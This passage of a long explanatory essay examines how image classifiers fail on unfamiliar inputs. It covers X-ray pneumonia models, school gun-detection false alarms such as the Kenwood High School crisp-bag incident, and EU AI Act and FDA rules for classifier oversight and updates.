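- **An extra category for everything else.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the new category but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training for low confidence on strange pictures.** This helped to detect most new kinds of object, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than ten percentage points.
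- **Combining several networks.** With more training data, the networks agree more closely, including on pictures unlike any of their examples, so their disagreement becomes a weaker warning.
- **Larger networks and more data.** These made detection better, but some unfamiliar pictures still had features that nothing could separate from familiar ones.

Rarity in the training data doesn't identify a picture's source either, although modelling how common each kind of picture is and rejecting the rare ones seems a more direct approach. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are centred on 2, with the same spread. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, −2 and 2 are equally rare, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. The program can't determine this without some information about the unfamiliar source.

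An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021), partly answers this objection. It reports that detection becomes more reliable when a separate detector is trained on labelled examples, with arbitrary images used as the unfamiliar inputs. This detector is at least trained to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. But the experiment with cups and skyscrapers suggests that it will do poorly on inputs unlike those arbitrary images.

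The objection is strongest when a strange picture could show anything, as it could for a classifier in a car on a public road. It is weaker for a hospital, which can predict many of the wrong pictures it will receive. Zech and colleagues needed to remove X-rays taken from the side, so they trained a filter for each of two hospital systems with only 200 labelled examples. The filters were right on 187 of 190 test X-rays from Mount Sinai and all 102 from Indiana. Li and colleagues accept that an extra category can work if its examples represent the pictures the classifier will receive.

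### A cat and another scanner

Cat photographs are easy to reject by this method. The hospital can collect thousands of ordinary photographs and train a small separate classifier to tell them from X-rays. The classifier could catch most of them by colour alone, because every pixel in a greyscale X-ray has equal values for red, green and blue. Rejecting photographs also does no harm, since no patient needs a diagnosis from one.

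An X-ray from another scanner is also easy to recognise if the hospital has examples from both machines, as the network that identified hospitals almost perfectly shows. Deciding what to do with the X-ray is harder, because the picture is of a real patient's lungs and the pneumonia classifier may well be right about them. A hospital that rejected every X-ray from its own scanners could not use the classifier it had bought.

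Li and colleagues therefore recommend that classifiers usually handle pictures from other hospitals instead of flagging them. The two aims can conflict, because a classifier handles these pictures best if its internal features stay the same when the scanner changes, and a detector that uses those features then can't detect the change.

The hospital still needs labelled X-rays from its own patients to find out whether the classifier works on them. If the classifier finds around 90% of pneumonia cases, the hospital needs roughly 140 cases to measure that share to within about five percentage points. At Indiana's rate of 1%, it would have to collect about 14,000 X-rays to get that many cases.

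## Gun detection on school cameras

A hospital where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia can eventually collect enough cases to test a classifier, but a school district that searches its camera footage for guns may go a year without a real one. Nearly all of the district's alarms will therefore be false, and staff dismiss most of them without anyone else noticing. On 20 October 2025, a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, led police officers to handcuff a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps.

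### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches pictures from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can pass them on to the school, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* The district's safety staff then validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it.

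At about 6:30 p.m., Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. Allen had a bag of Doritos from his coach. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from a complaint the students later filed in court, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

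| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

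Officers drew their guns, ordered the students to their knees and searched for a gun, but found none. According to the complaint, they handcuffed all four students and searched them and their belongings. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which draws on body-camera footage, says police detained all four but searched only one.

### A crisp bag or a hand

People who have seen the image disagree about what in it looked like a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The students also say in their complaint that the software flagged the bag. But Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. It reported an unidentified item extending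 slightly beyond his fingers, held at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. Allen described the pose differently in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*: "it was two hands and one finger out".

Lighting could well have played a part, since the alert came more than half an hour after sunset. Both explanations could also be true. The detector analyses a patch of pixels that contains both the hand and the object, and people holding guns in training pictures grip them in certain ways. The grip could therefore become a shortcut, like the corner markers on X-rays. Omnilert could test this by editing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their X-rays. It could replace only the bag, then only the hand, and see which change lowers the detector's confidence more.

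The cause of the alert would affect what to add to the training set. If it was the shiny packaging, labelled pictures of crisp packets might prevent the next alert. If it was the grip, a phone or a wallet held the same way could also set off the alarm.

Omnilert describes its training pictures as hand-curated and says it prefers quality to quantity, according to Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025). The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes the company's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. Those objects are sensible choices, but students carry many other things, and someone has to think of them beforehand, as with toys and sofas for the cat classifier.

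### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general opened the investigation after complaints that the software was ineffective and targeted students of colour. The report came out in late 2025. It is not listed on the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Current Reports* page, which has entries from August to November 2026, so the details come from press accounts, mainly The Baltimore Banner's.

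According to the report, the software searched pictures from 9,500 cameras, though the district had said "over 7,000". The software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The New Republic and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describe the other 99% as false positives, meaning alarms when no gun is there. Most probably were, but an alert about a police officer's own pistol, for example, would be correct and still not require a call. An alert that did require a call may also have been false.

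Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond, and the district says it notifies the others to keep them informed. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. According to the report, zooming in on a phone screen could make someone overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

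The district said it trained principals in person before switching the system on, but investigators could not confirm this because they received no attendance logs. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica report, the principal had no training on Omnilert and wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. That doubt was gone by the time patrol officers set out to find a suspicious person with a weapon.

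The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners in November.

The report also says that Omnilert "did not show any bias", since it analyses moving objects and does not consider race or gender. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the same conclusion. This reasoning is incomplete, because networks can respond to characteristics that nobody gave them as inputs, as when X-ray classifiers recognised a patient's sex. A gun detector could produce more false alarms for one group if, for example, the contrast between hand and object affects its output. The district would have to compare false-alert rates between groups to check for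 this.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the police if the students had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education and several school and police officials. No court has ruled on their allegations. According to the complaint, the alert had a confidence of 90%, and Omnilert's reviewers approved the image before forwarding it. The students also accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*.

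Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the principal had overridden the cancellation. The district had said that she didn't know about the cancellation when she contacted the school's officer, and the inspector general's account supports this. According to the complaint, the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. The principal and the school's officer later exchanged joking texts about the incident, according to the complaint.

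The students want damages and a court order that stops the district from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them, says on its page *Omnilert* that these procedures must cover checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert said that it would respond in court, that the incident "should not have happened", and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. In October 2025, however, it had said that its system "operated as designed", as quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The superintendent at the time said much the same. They have a point about the software, because a detector designed to send people images of anything that might be a gun will often send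 images of other objects.

### One false alert in 28 million frames

Engel also told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County gets 12 false positives a day. He gave no source for the number, but it is plausible. At that rate, the system would have sent about 3,000 to 7,000 false alerts between spring 2024, when every school had it, and the Kenwood incident, depending on whether weekends and holidays count. The inspector general reported "thousands" over a slightly longer period.

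A rough calculation, using some assumed inputs, can show how rarely the software makes a mistake and how few of its alerts are right.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 9,500 | Inspector general |
| Frames analysed per camera | 1 per second | Assumed |
| Hours of analysis per day | 10 | Assumed |
| False alerts per day | 12 | Students' lawyer |
| School days per year | 180 | Assumed |
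| Guns visible on camera per year | 1 | Assumed |

The cameras produce 9,500 × 3,600 × 10 = 342 million frames a day, so 12 false alerts a day is about one for every 28 million frames, which is a very low rate per frame. A single camera would cause a false alert about once every 790 days.

Over a school year, though, the district would receive 12 × 180 = 2,160 false alerts. If the software also caught the one visible gun, about 1 alert in 2,160 would be real. The share of alerts that are correct is called precision, and here it is less than 0.05%. Precision is so low because the base rate, the share of all inputs that contain what the software is looking for, is very low. With so many harmless frames, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

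Precision depends only on the numbers of real and false alerts, so the assumed frame rate and hours don't affect it, but the number of visible guns does. With ten visible guns a year, about 1 alert in 217 would be real. For half the alerts to be real with only one gun a year, the software could raise only one false alert in about 62 billion frames.

If guns were much more common in the detector's training pictures than they are in schools, the 90% confidence in the complaint must be corrected downward before it can be read as the chance that Allen had a gun. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, and its confidence was accurate for that mixture. A confidence of 90% would then mean that a picture like this one was nine times as common among the gun pictures as among the others. If only one in a million objects that students carry past the cameras is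 a gun, the odds that such a picture shows a gun are 9 to 1 million, or about 1 in 111,000. Omnilert may calculate its confidence differently, but the number would still need this kind of correction.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but more false negatives, which are guns that the system fails to report. In a made-up example, a detector scores 10,000 harmless objects a day and, again, one visible gun a year. The scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of guns follow one centred on 4. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

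| Alert threshold | False alerts per day | Visible guns missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 2% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 3 | 13 | 16% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 50% | 1 in 115 |

Moving the threshold from 3 to 4 removes nearly all the false alerts, but the detector misses half the guns, and more than 99% of the remaining alerts are still false. Better training could improve both figures. If the scores of guns were centred on 5 instead of 4, a threshold of 4 would give the same 0.3 false alerts a day, but the detector would miss only 16% of guns.

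Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The same reasoning applies to designing a car to brake for something that might be a pedestrian. This approach works if false alerts are easy to handle. If a trained employee can dismiss one in a minute, 2,160 alerts a year take 36 hours, which is little time to spend for a better chance of catching a gun.

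False alerts are much more harmful if they can bring armed police to a school. Sending every alert to 15 people, as happened with the one at Kenwood, would produce 32,400 notifications a year. If one in 10,000 of them led someone to call the police about an alert that colleagues had already cancelled, the district would have about three such calls a year. A low threshold is therefore reasonable only if the procedures for reviewing and cancelling alerts are very reliable.

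### The clarinet and the limits of review

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown because a gun detector mistook a student's clarinet for a firearm. The school used software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that trains it on pictures of more than 100 types of firearm. The company's analysts confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed.

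The school's principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". This suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the pose may have misled the analysts as well as the software.

Human review can still remove many false alerts. If a reviewer rejects 99% of false alerts and passes 95% of real ones, about 22 of the 2,160 false alerts in the Baltimore County calculation would remain, and roughly 1 in 24 of the alerts passed on would be real. If a second reviewer were equally accurate and made mistakes independently of the first, only one false alert would get through every four or five years, and about four in five of the alerts passed on would be real.

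If an object in an unclear picture looks like a gun to one reviewer, it is likely to look like a gun to another, so their mistakes aren't independent. A second reviewer helps more if they have different information, such as video from before and after the alert, or knowledge that the school band is rehearsing. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff forwarded the image within seconds, while the district's reviewers took up to two minutes and recognised the mistake. The extra time may have helped, but one case isn't enough to tell.

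Taking longer to check an image delays help when the gun is real. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, such systems reportedly need less than five seconds to capture an image, validate it and send officers. That speed helps in a shooting, but it leaves a reviewer almost no time to look at anything besides the picture.

Reviewing alerts is also difficult because guns are rare. Someone who has dismissed thousands of false alerts may dismiss a real one out of habit. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warns of the opposite tendency, to trust an automated alert even when the evidence contradicts it. Schools could measure both tendencies by mixing staged alerts with known answers into the ones reviewers check.

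A correct review helps only if the people who act on the alert learn the result. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. The dispatchers' check could have stopped the response to Kenwood even though the principal had missed the cancellation. The inspector general's recommendations would mainly have made her less likely to miss it. A simpler change would be to send alerts to principals only after district staff have validated them, though principals would then learn of a real gun a minute or two later.

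### The shooting at Antioch High School

Reviewers also miss any gun that the software doesn't flag. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's system running, but it raised no alarm about his gun before he fired.

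Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun wasn't visible because of where it and the shooter were, and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. The company later told Undark that the student had not brandished the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on gun detection for all eligible cameras where they can, which suggests that some of Antioch's cameras weren't using it.

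A student injured in the shooting, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system on 1 May 2026. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that his complaint quotes a school district spokesperson as saying that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". This differs from Fraser's explanation. The software can't recognise a gun that is hidden from the cameras, but missing a visible gun because it is too far away shows a limit of the software or the cameras.

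The lawsuit also alleges that Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website after the shooting and added a warning about false alerts.

A detector's miss rate normally counts only guns that appear in the test pictures, so it can overstate how well the whole system works. Suppose cameras with detection cover half of the places where a student might draw a gun, the detector recognises 84% of the guns in view, and reviewers pass 95% of those alerts. The system will then report 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.95, or about 40%, of drawn guns. A better classifier can't raise that above 50%, because half the guns are never in view. Unlike a camera, a metal detector at the entrance can find a gun under a coat, but Antioch High School had no metal detectors.

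Even a correct alert may come too late. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived about two minutes after police sent out the call. The Nashville student fired all his shots in 17 seconds, so an alert could have helped only if a camera had detected the gun well before he started shooting.

### What evidence there is of benefit

Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI weapons detection has prevented a shooting in a school or a similar real-world setting. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of such systems, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that their success in real use is still unknown and needs more research.

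Most of the available evidence comes from the systems' sellers and buyers. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", but Undark gives no separate figure for real ones. Finding a realistic toy gun may be useful, since police could mistake it for a real one too, but it doesn't show that the system has prevented a shooting. Seminole County's school district, which pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for the software used in Oviedo, would not say whether the software had ever stopped a real threat. Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said that school and police officials had shown him cases where Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the district's statement doesn't describe any.

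School shootings are too rare for one district to learn much by comparing the years before and after it installed a detector. But the district could measure how often the detector misses a gun by having staff carry replicas past the cameras when no students are present. If the system detected the gun in all of 100 independently chosen passes, its true miss rate under those conditions would probably be below 3%. The district would need to vary the lighting, distance and grip, and to include places with poor camera coverage.

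Some critics doubt that faster warnings address the main problem. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had never seen one with "a lack of notification", and that the money could have gone to a counsellor for a student in crisis. Baltimore County's three-year contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million, or about $5,250 a year for each of 165 schools. If a counsellor costs $90,000 a year, the same money would pay for nine or ten of them for those three years.

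## Legal requirements for classifiers in medicine and security

From August 2028, the European Union's AI Act will require a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia to meet rules on data, accuracy and human oversight. The Act, which became law in 2024, bases its requirements on a system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't mention searching camera footage for weapons, so a school gun detector like the one in Baltimore County probably won't have to meet the same rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical classifiers before they go on sale, and a maker can get advance approval for how it plans to retrain one.

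### Which classifiers are high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education and law enforcement.

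The list covers narrower uses than its area names suggest. Under education, it covers admissions, grading and watching for cheating in exams. Under law enforcement, it includes lie detectors and programs that assess evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime. A gun detector does none of these things, and it doesn't identify people, so the biometrics entries don't cover it either.

| Classifier | High-risk? | Reason |
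|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray classifier | Yes | It is a medical device and normally needs an outside assessment |
| Street camera that identifies passers-by | Yes | The list includes remote biometric identification, and the Act bans most live use by police |
| Face login on a phone | No | The list leaves out systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
| School gun detector | Probably not | No use on the list matches it |
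| Pedestrian detector in a car | Duties don't apply directly | Vehicle law applies instead |
| Camera-controlled cat flap | No | It has no safety role and no listed use |

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. They confirm that a system can't be high-risk on the basis of the list if its purpose matches no use on it, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains. They also state that human involvement doesn't change a system's category, so the maker of an X-ray classifier can't avoid the duties by having a radiologist check every answer. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission can add uses to the list.

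The meaning of "safety component" is less settled. Under the draft guidelines, a system also qualifies if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker says it is meant for efficiency. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of programs that time lift doors. Two months later, EU legislators amended the definition because they thought it covered too many systems. The recitals, which explain the amendment, describe a safety function as one that prevents or reduces risks to people or property, and convenience alone doesn't count. A camera that holds a lift door open for a passenger would still qualify, but one that only counts people to shorten the wait might not. The change doesn't affect the X-ray classifier, which is a medical device in its own right.

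### What the Act would require of a pneumonia classifier

The pneumonia network from Zech's group is an example of what the duties would mean in practice. Its AUC was 0.931 on the mixed test set and 0.815 in Indiana.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a maker to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life and to reduce them. The maker must also test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Researchers have known since 2018 that a network can base its diagnosis partly on which hospital an X-ray came from, so a maker would struggle to argue that this risk was unforeseeable. The article also covers foreseeable misuse, such as giving a chest X-ray classifier an X-ray of a shoulder, though it is less clear that giving it a photograph of a cat would count.

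Article 10 requires the training and test sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and suited to the places where the maker intends people to use the system. A Covid classifier that learned from sick adults and healthy children would clearly fail this requirement. It is less clear whether the pneumonia network would fail, because the Act doesn't say how many hospitals the data must come from.

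Makers may also use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to check for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems. A European school could therefore have a legal basis for comparing a gun detector's false alarms between ethnic groups, even if the detector isn't high-risk.

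Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its answers and stop it. The design must also let them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Two people checking the Ningbo picture would probably have noticed the bus. But confirmation isn't enough on its own, since reviewers in Baltimore County correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert and police still came.

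Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the maker measured it. The maker of the pneumonia network could truthfully report either 0.931 or 0.815, but a hospital in a third state would learn much more from the second figure.

The same article requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, but doesn't specify a test. The choice of test matters because improvement on one may not carry over to another. In the ImageNet-R study, the training method that most reduced a ResNet-50's errors on drawings and toys barely improved its accuracy on difficult photographs. An X-ray classifier could likewise pass a test on images with added noise but fail on images from a new scanner.

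### Missing standards and later dates

Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. If a maker follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the matching requirement. The committees that write the standards will therefore largely decide what counts as robust.

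The EU's standards for AI are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard came out in October 2026, but it covers quality management, which is how a company organises and documents its work. The rest were still in development. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

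The delay was one reason for the July amendment, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for medical devices and other regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. European Parliament Research gave the same dates on 21 October 2026.

The Commission could still reduce the duties for medical devices, because the amendment lets it limit specific requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Systems on sale before the dates are exempt until their makers change the design significantly, which gives makers a reason to leave old classifiers as they are.

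### Locked and updated models

A locked model keeps the same weights until its maker installs a new version. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the US market as locked. Locking ensures that hospitals use exactly the version that passed the tests, but the model can't adapt when a hospital buys new scanners. Retraining could fix that, but the old test results wouldn't apply to the new weights.

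In the United States, a maker generally needs a new FDA application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its planned changes when it first applies to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further application. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the maker specified at the first one.

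The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and replaced it with a new edition on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Both editions recommend that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists the August edition as final. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan can face seizure of its devices or a court order.

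A plan can also cover automatic updates, or different versions for different hospitals. Local versions could help with the differences between scanners, but test results from one hospital would then be weaker evidence of how well another hospital's version works. For automatic updates, the 2024 edition suggests that makers limit how far the model can change.

### One X-ray classifier under a change plan

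The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. It moves suspicious X-rays up the queue so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The maker wants to retrain it to find more misplaced tubes and work with additional X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

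Suppose the program flags 85% of misplaced tubes and also flags 10% of correctly placed ones. It works with machines A and B, and the maker wants to add machine C. The plan sets these limits for a new version:

- **Misplaced tubes:** the 95% confidence interval for the share it flags must lie entirely above 85%.
- **Correctly placed tubes:** the interval for the share it flags must lie entirely below 12%.
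- **Machine C:** performance must be equivalent to performance on A and B.

The maker collects new X-rays from 12 hospitals. It trains the program on X-rays from eight of them and tests it on X-rays from the other four, because the FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites from the training data. If the X-rays were split at random, the program could again score well by recognising the hospital. The program's developers must not have access to the test set.

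The new version flags 540 of the 600 misplaced tubes in the test set, or 90%. The confidence interval runs from 87.6% to 92.4%, so the version meets the first limit. If the test set had contained only 100 misplaced tubes, the same 90% would have had an interval from about 84% to 96%, and the version would have failed. It also flags 550 of 5,000 correctly placed tubes, or 11%, and the upper end of that interval is 11.9%, just within the second limit.

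The results for each machine are less encouraging:

| X-ray machine | Misplaced tubes | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 480 | 456 | 95% |
| C | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| All | 600 | 540 | 90% |

The program misses three in ten misplaced tubes on machine C, but the overall figure doesn't show this. The maker has to record the failure and can't add machine C. The maker could still release the new version for machines A and B if that change passes its own tests.

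The FDA also asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it. If each version were compared only with the one before and allowed to be two points worse, five updates could lose ten points without any of them failing.

Using the same test set repeatedly also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. If a maker tests 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a separate 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. The FDA therefore asks how the maker will prevent developers from learning too much about the test set. It also asks how the maker will keep the data up to date, so a set fixed for one round of testing may need new X-rays before the next.

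After release, the maker tracks errors and tells hospitals what has changed. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan to go back to an earlier version if necessary. Monitoring this program is fairly easy, because radiologists read every X-ray anyway and can report any misplaced tubes it missed, but detecting a decline takes time. If a hospital sees ten misplaced tubes a month and the share flagged drops from 90% to 70%, it should expect three misses a month instead of one. A program that still worked properly would miss three or more in about 7% of months, so one bad month is weak evidence of a decline. It would miss nine or more in three months only about 0.2% of the time.

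The plan covers only the changes it describes. In the FDA's example, the maker uses the same X-rays to train the program to detect collapsed lungs. Even if the program detects them just as well as it detects misplaced tubes, the maker needs a new application. This requirement seems reasonable because the program could be relying on the treatment tubes that Zech's group pointed out in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

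### Delays, foreseeable failures and new scanners

These duties are easiest to justify where researchers already know how classifiers fail. For example, a requirement to test at separate sites would have exposed much of the weakness that DeGrave's group found in Covid classifiers. Makers have less incentive to run such tests voluntarily because the results usually make the product look worse.

Critics mainly object that review delays useful improvements. The EU's legislators accept part of this criticism. In the July amendment, they blame late standards and slow preparation by national authorities for a heavier burden than expected. A maker that doesn't know which test will satisfy the law may spend money on the wrong one or postpone a product.

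The more often updates go wrong, the more delay is worth accepting. Suppose hospitals using the feeding-tube program see 2,000 misplaced tubes a year, and a good update flags five more in every 100 than the current version. If a new application takes six months, delaying a good update means 50 fewer flags. Suppose also that a bad update flags 20 fewer in every 100 and that hospitals take three months to notice, which means 100 fewer flags. Even if review stopped every bad update, the six-month wait would be worthwhile only if more than one update in three was bad. If a change plan cut the delay to one month, testing would be worthwhile if more than about one in 13 was bad.

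This calculation favours change plans over repeated applications, but it assumes that the tests catch every bad update. If they caught only half, more than one update in seven would have to be bad to justify even a one-month delay. Tests can miss bad updates because images from the test hospitals may contain the same shortcut as the training images. They also can't include future scanners. A certificate might then make a hospital too confident in the classifier.

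Monitoring after sale is the only part of either set of rules that can catch a change nobody predicted. Paulsen, an FDA official responsible for digital health, has presented several colleagues' view that AI performance should be monitored where people use it. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Monitoring works well for feeding tubes because radiologists soon find out which ones the program missed. A school that monitored its gun detector would learn about false alarms every week, but it might never learn about a gun the detector missed.
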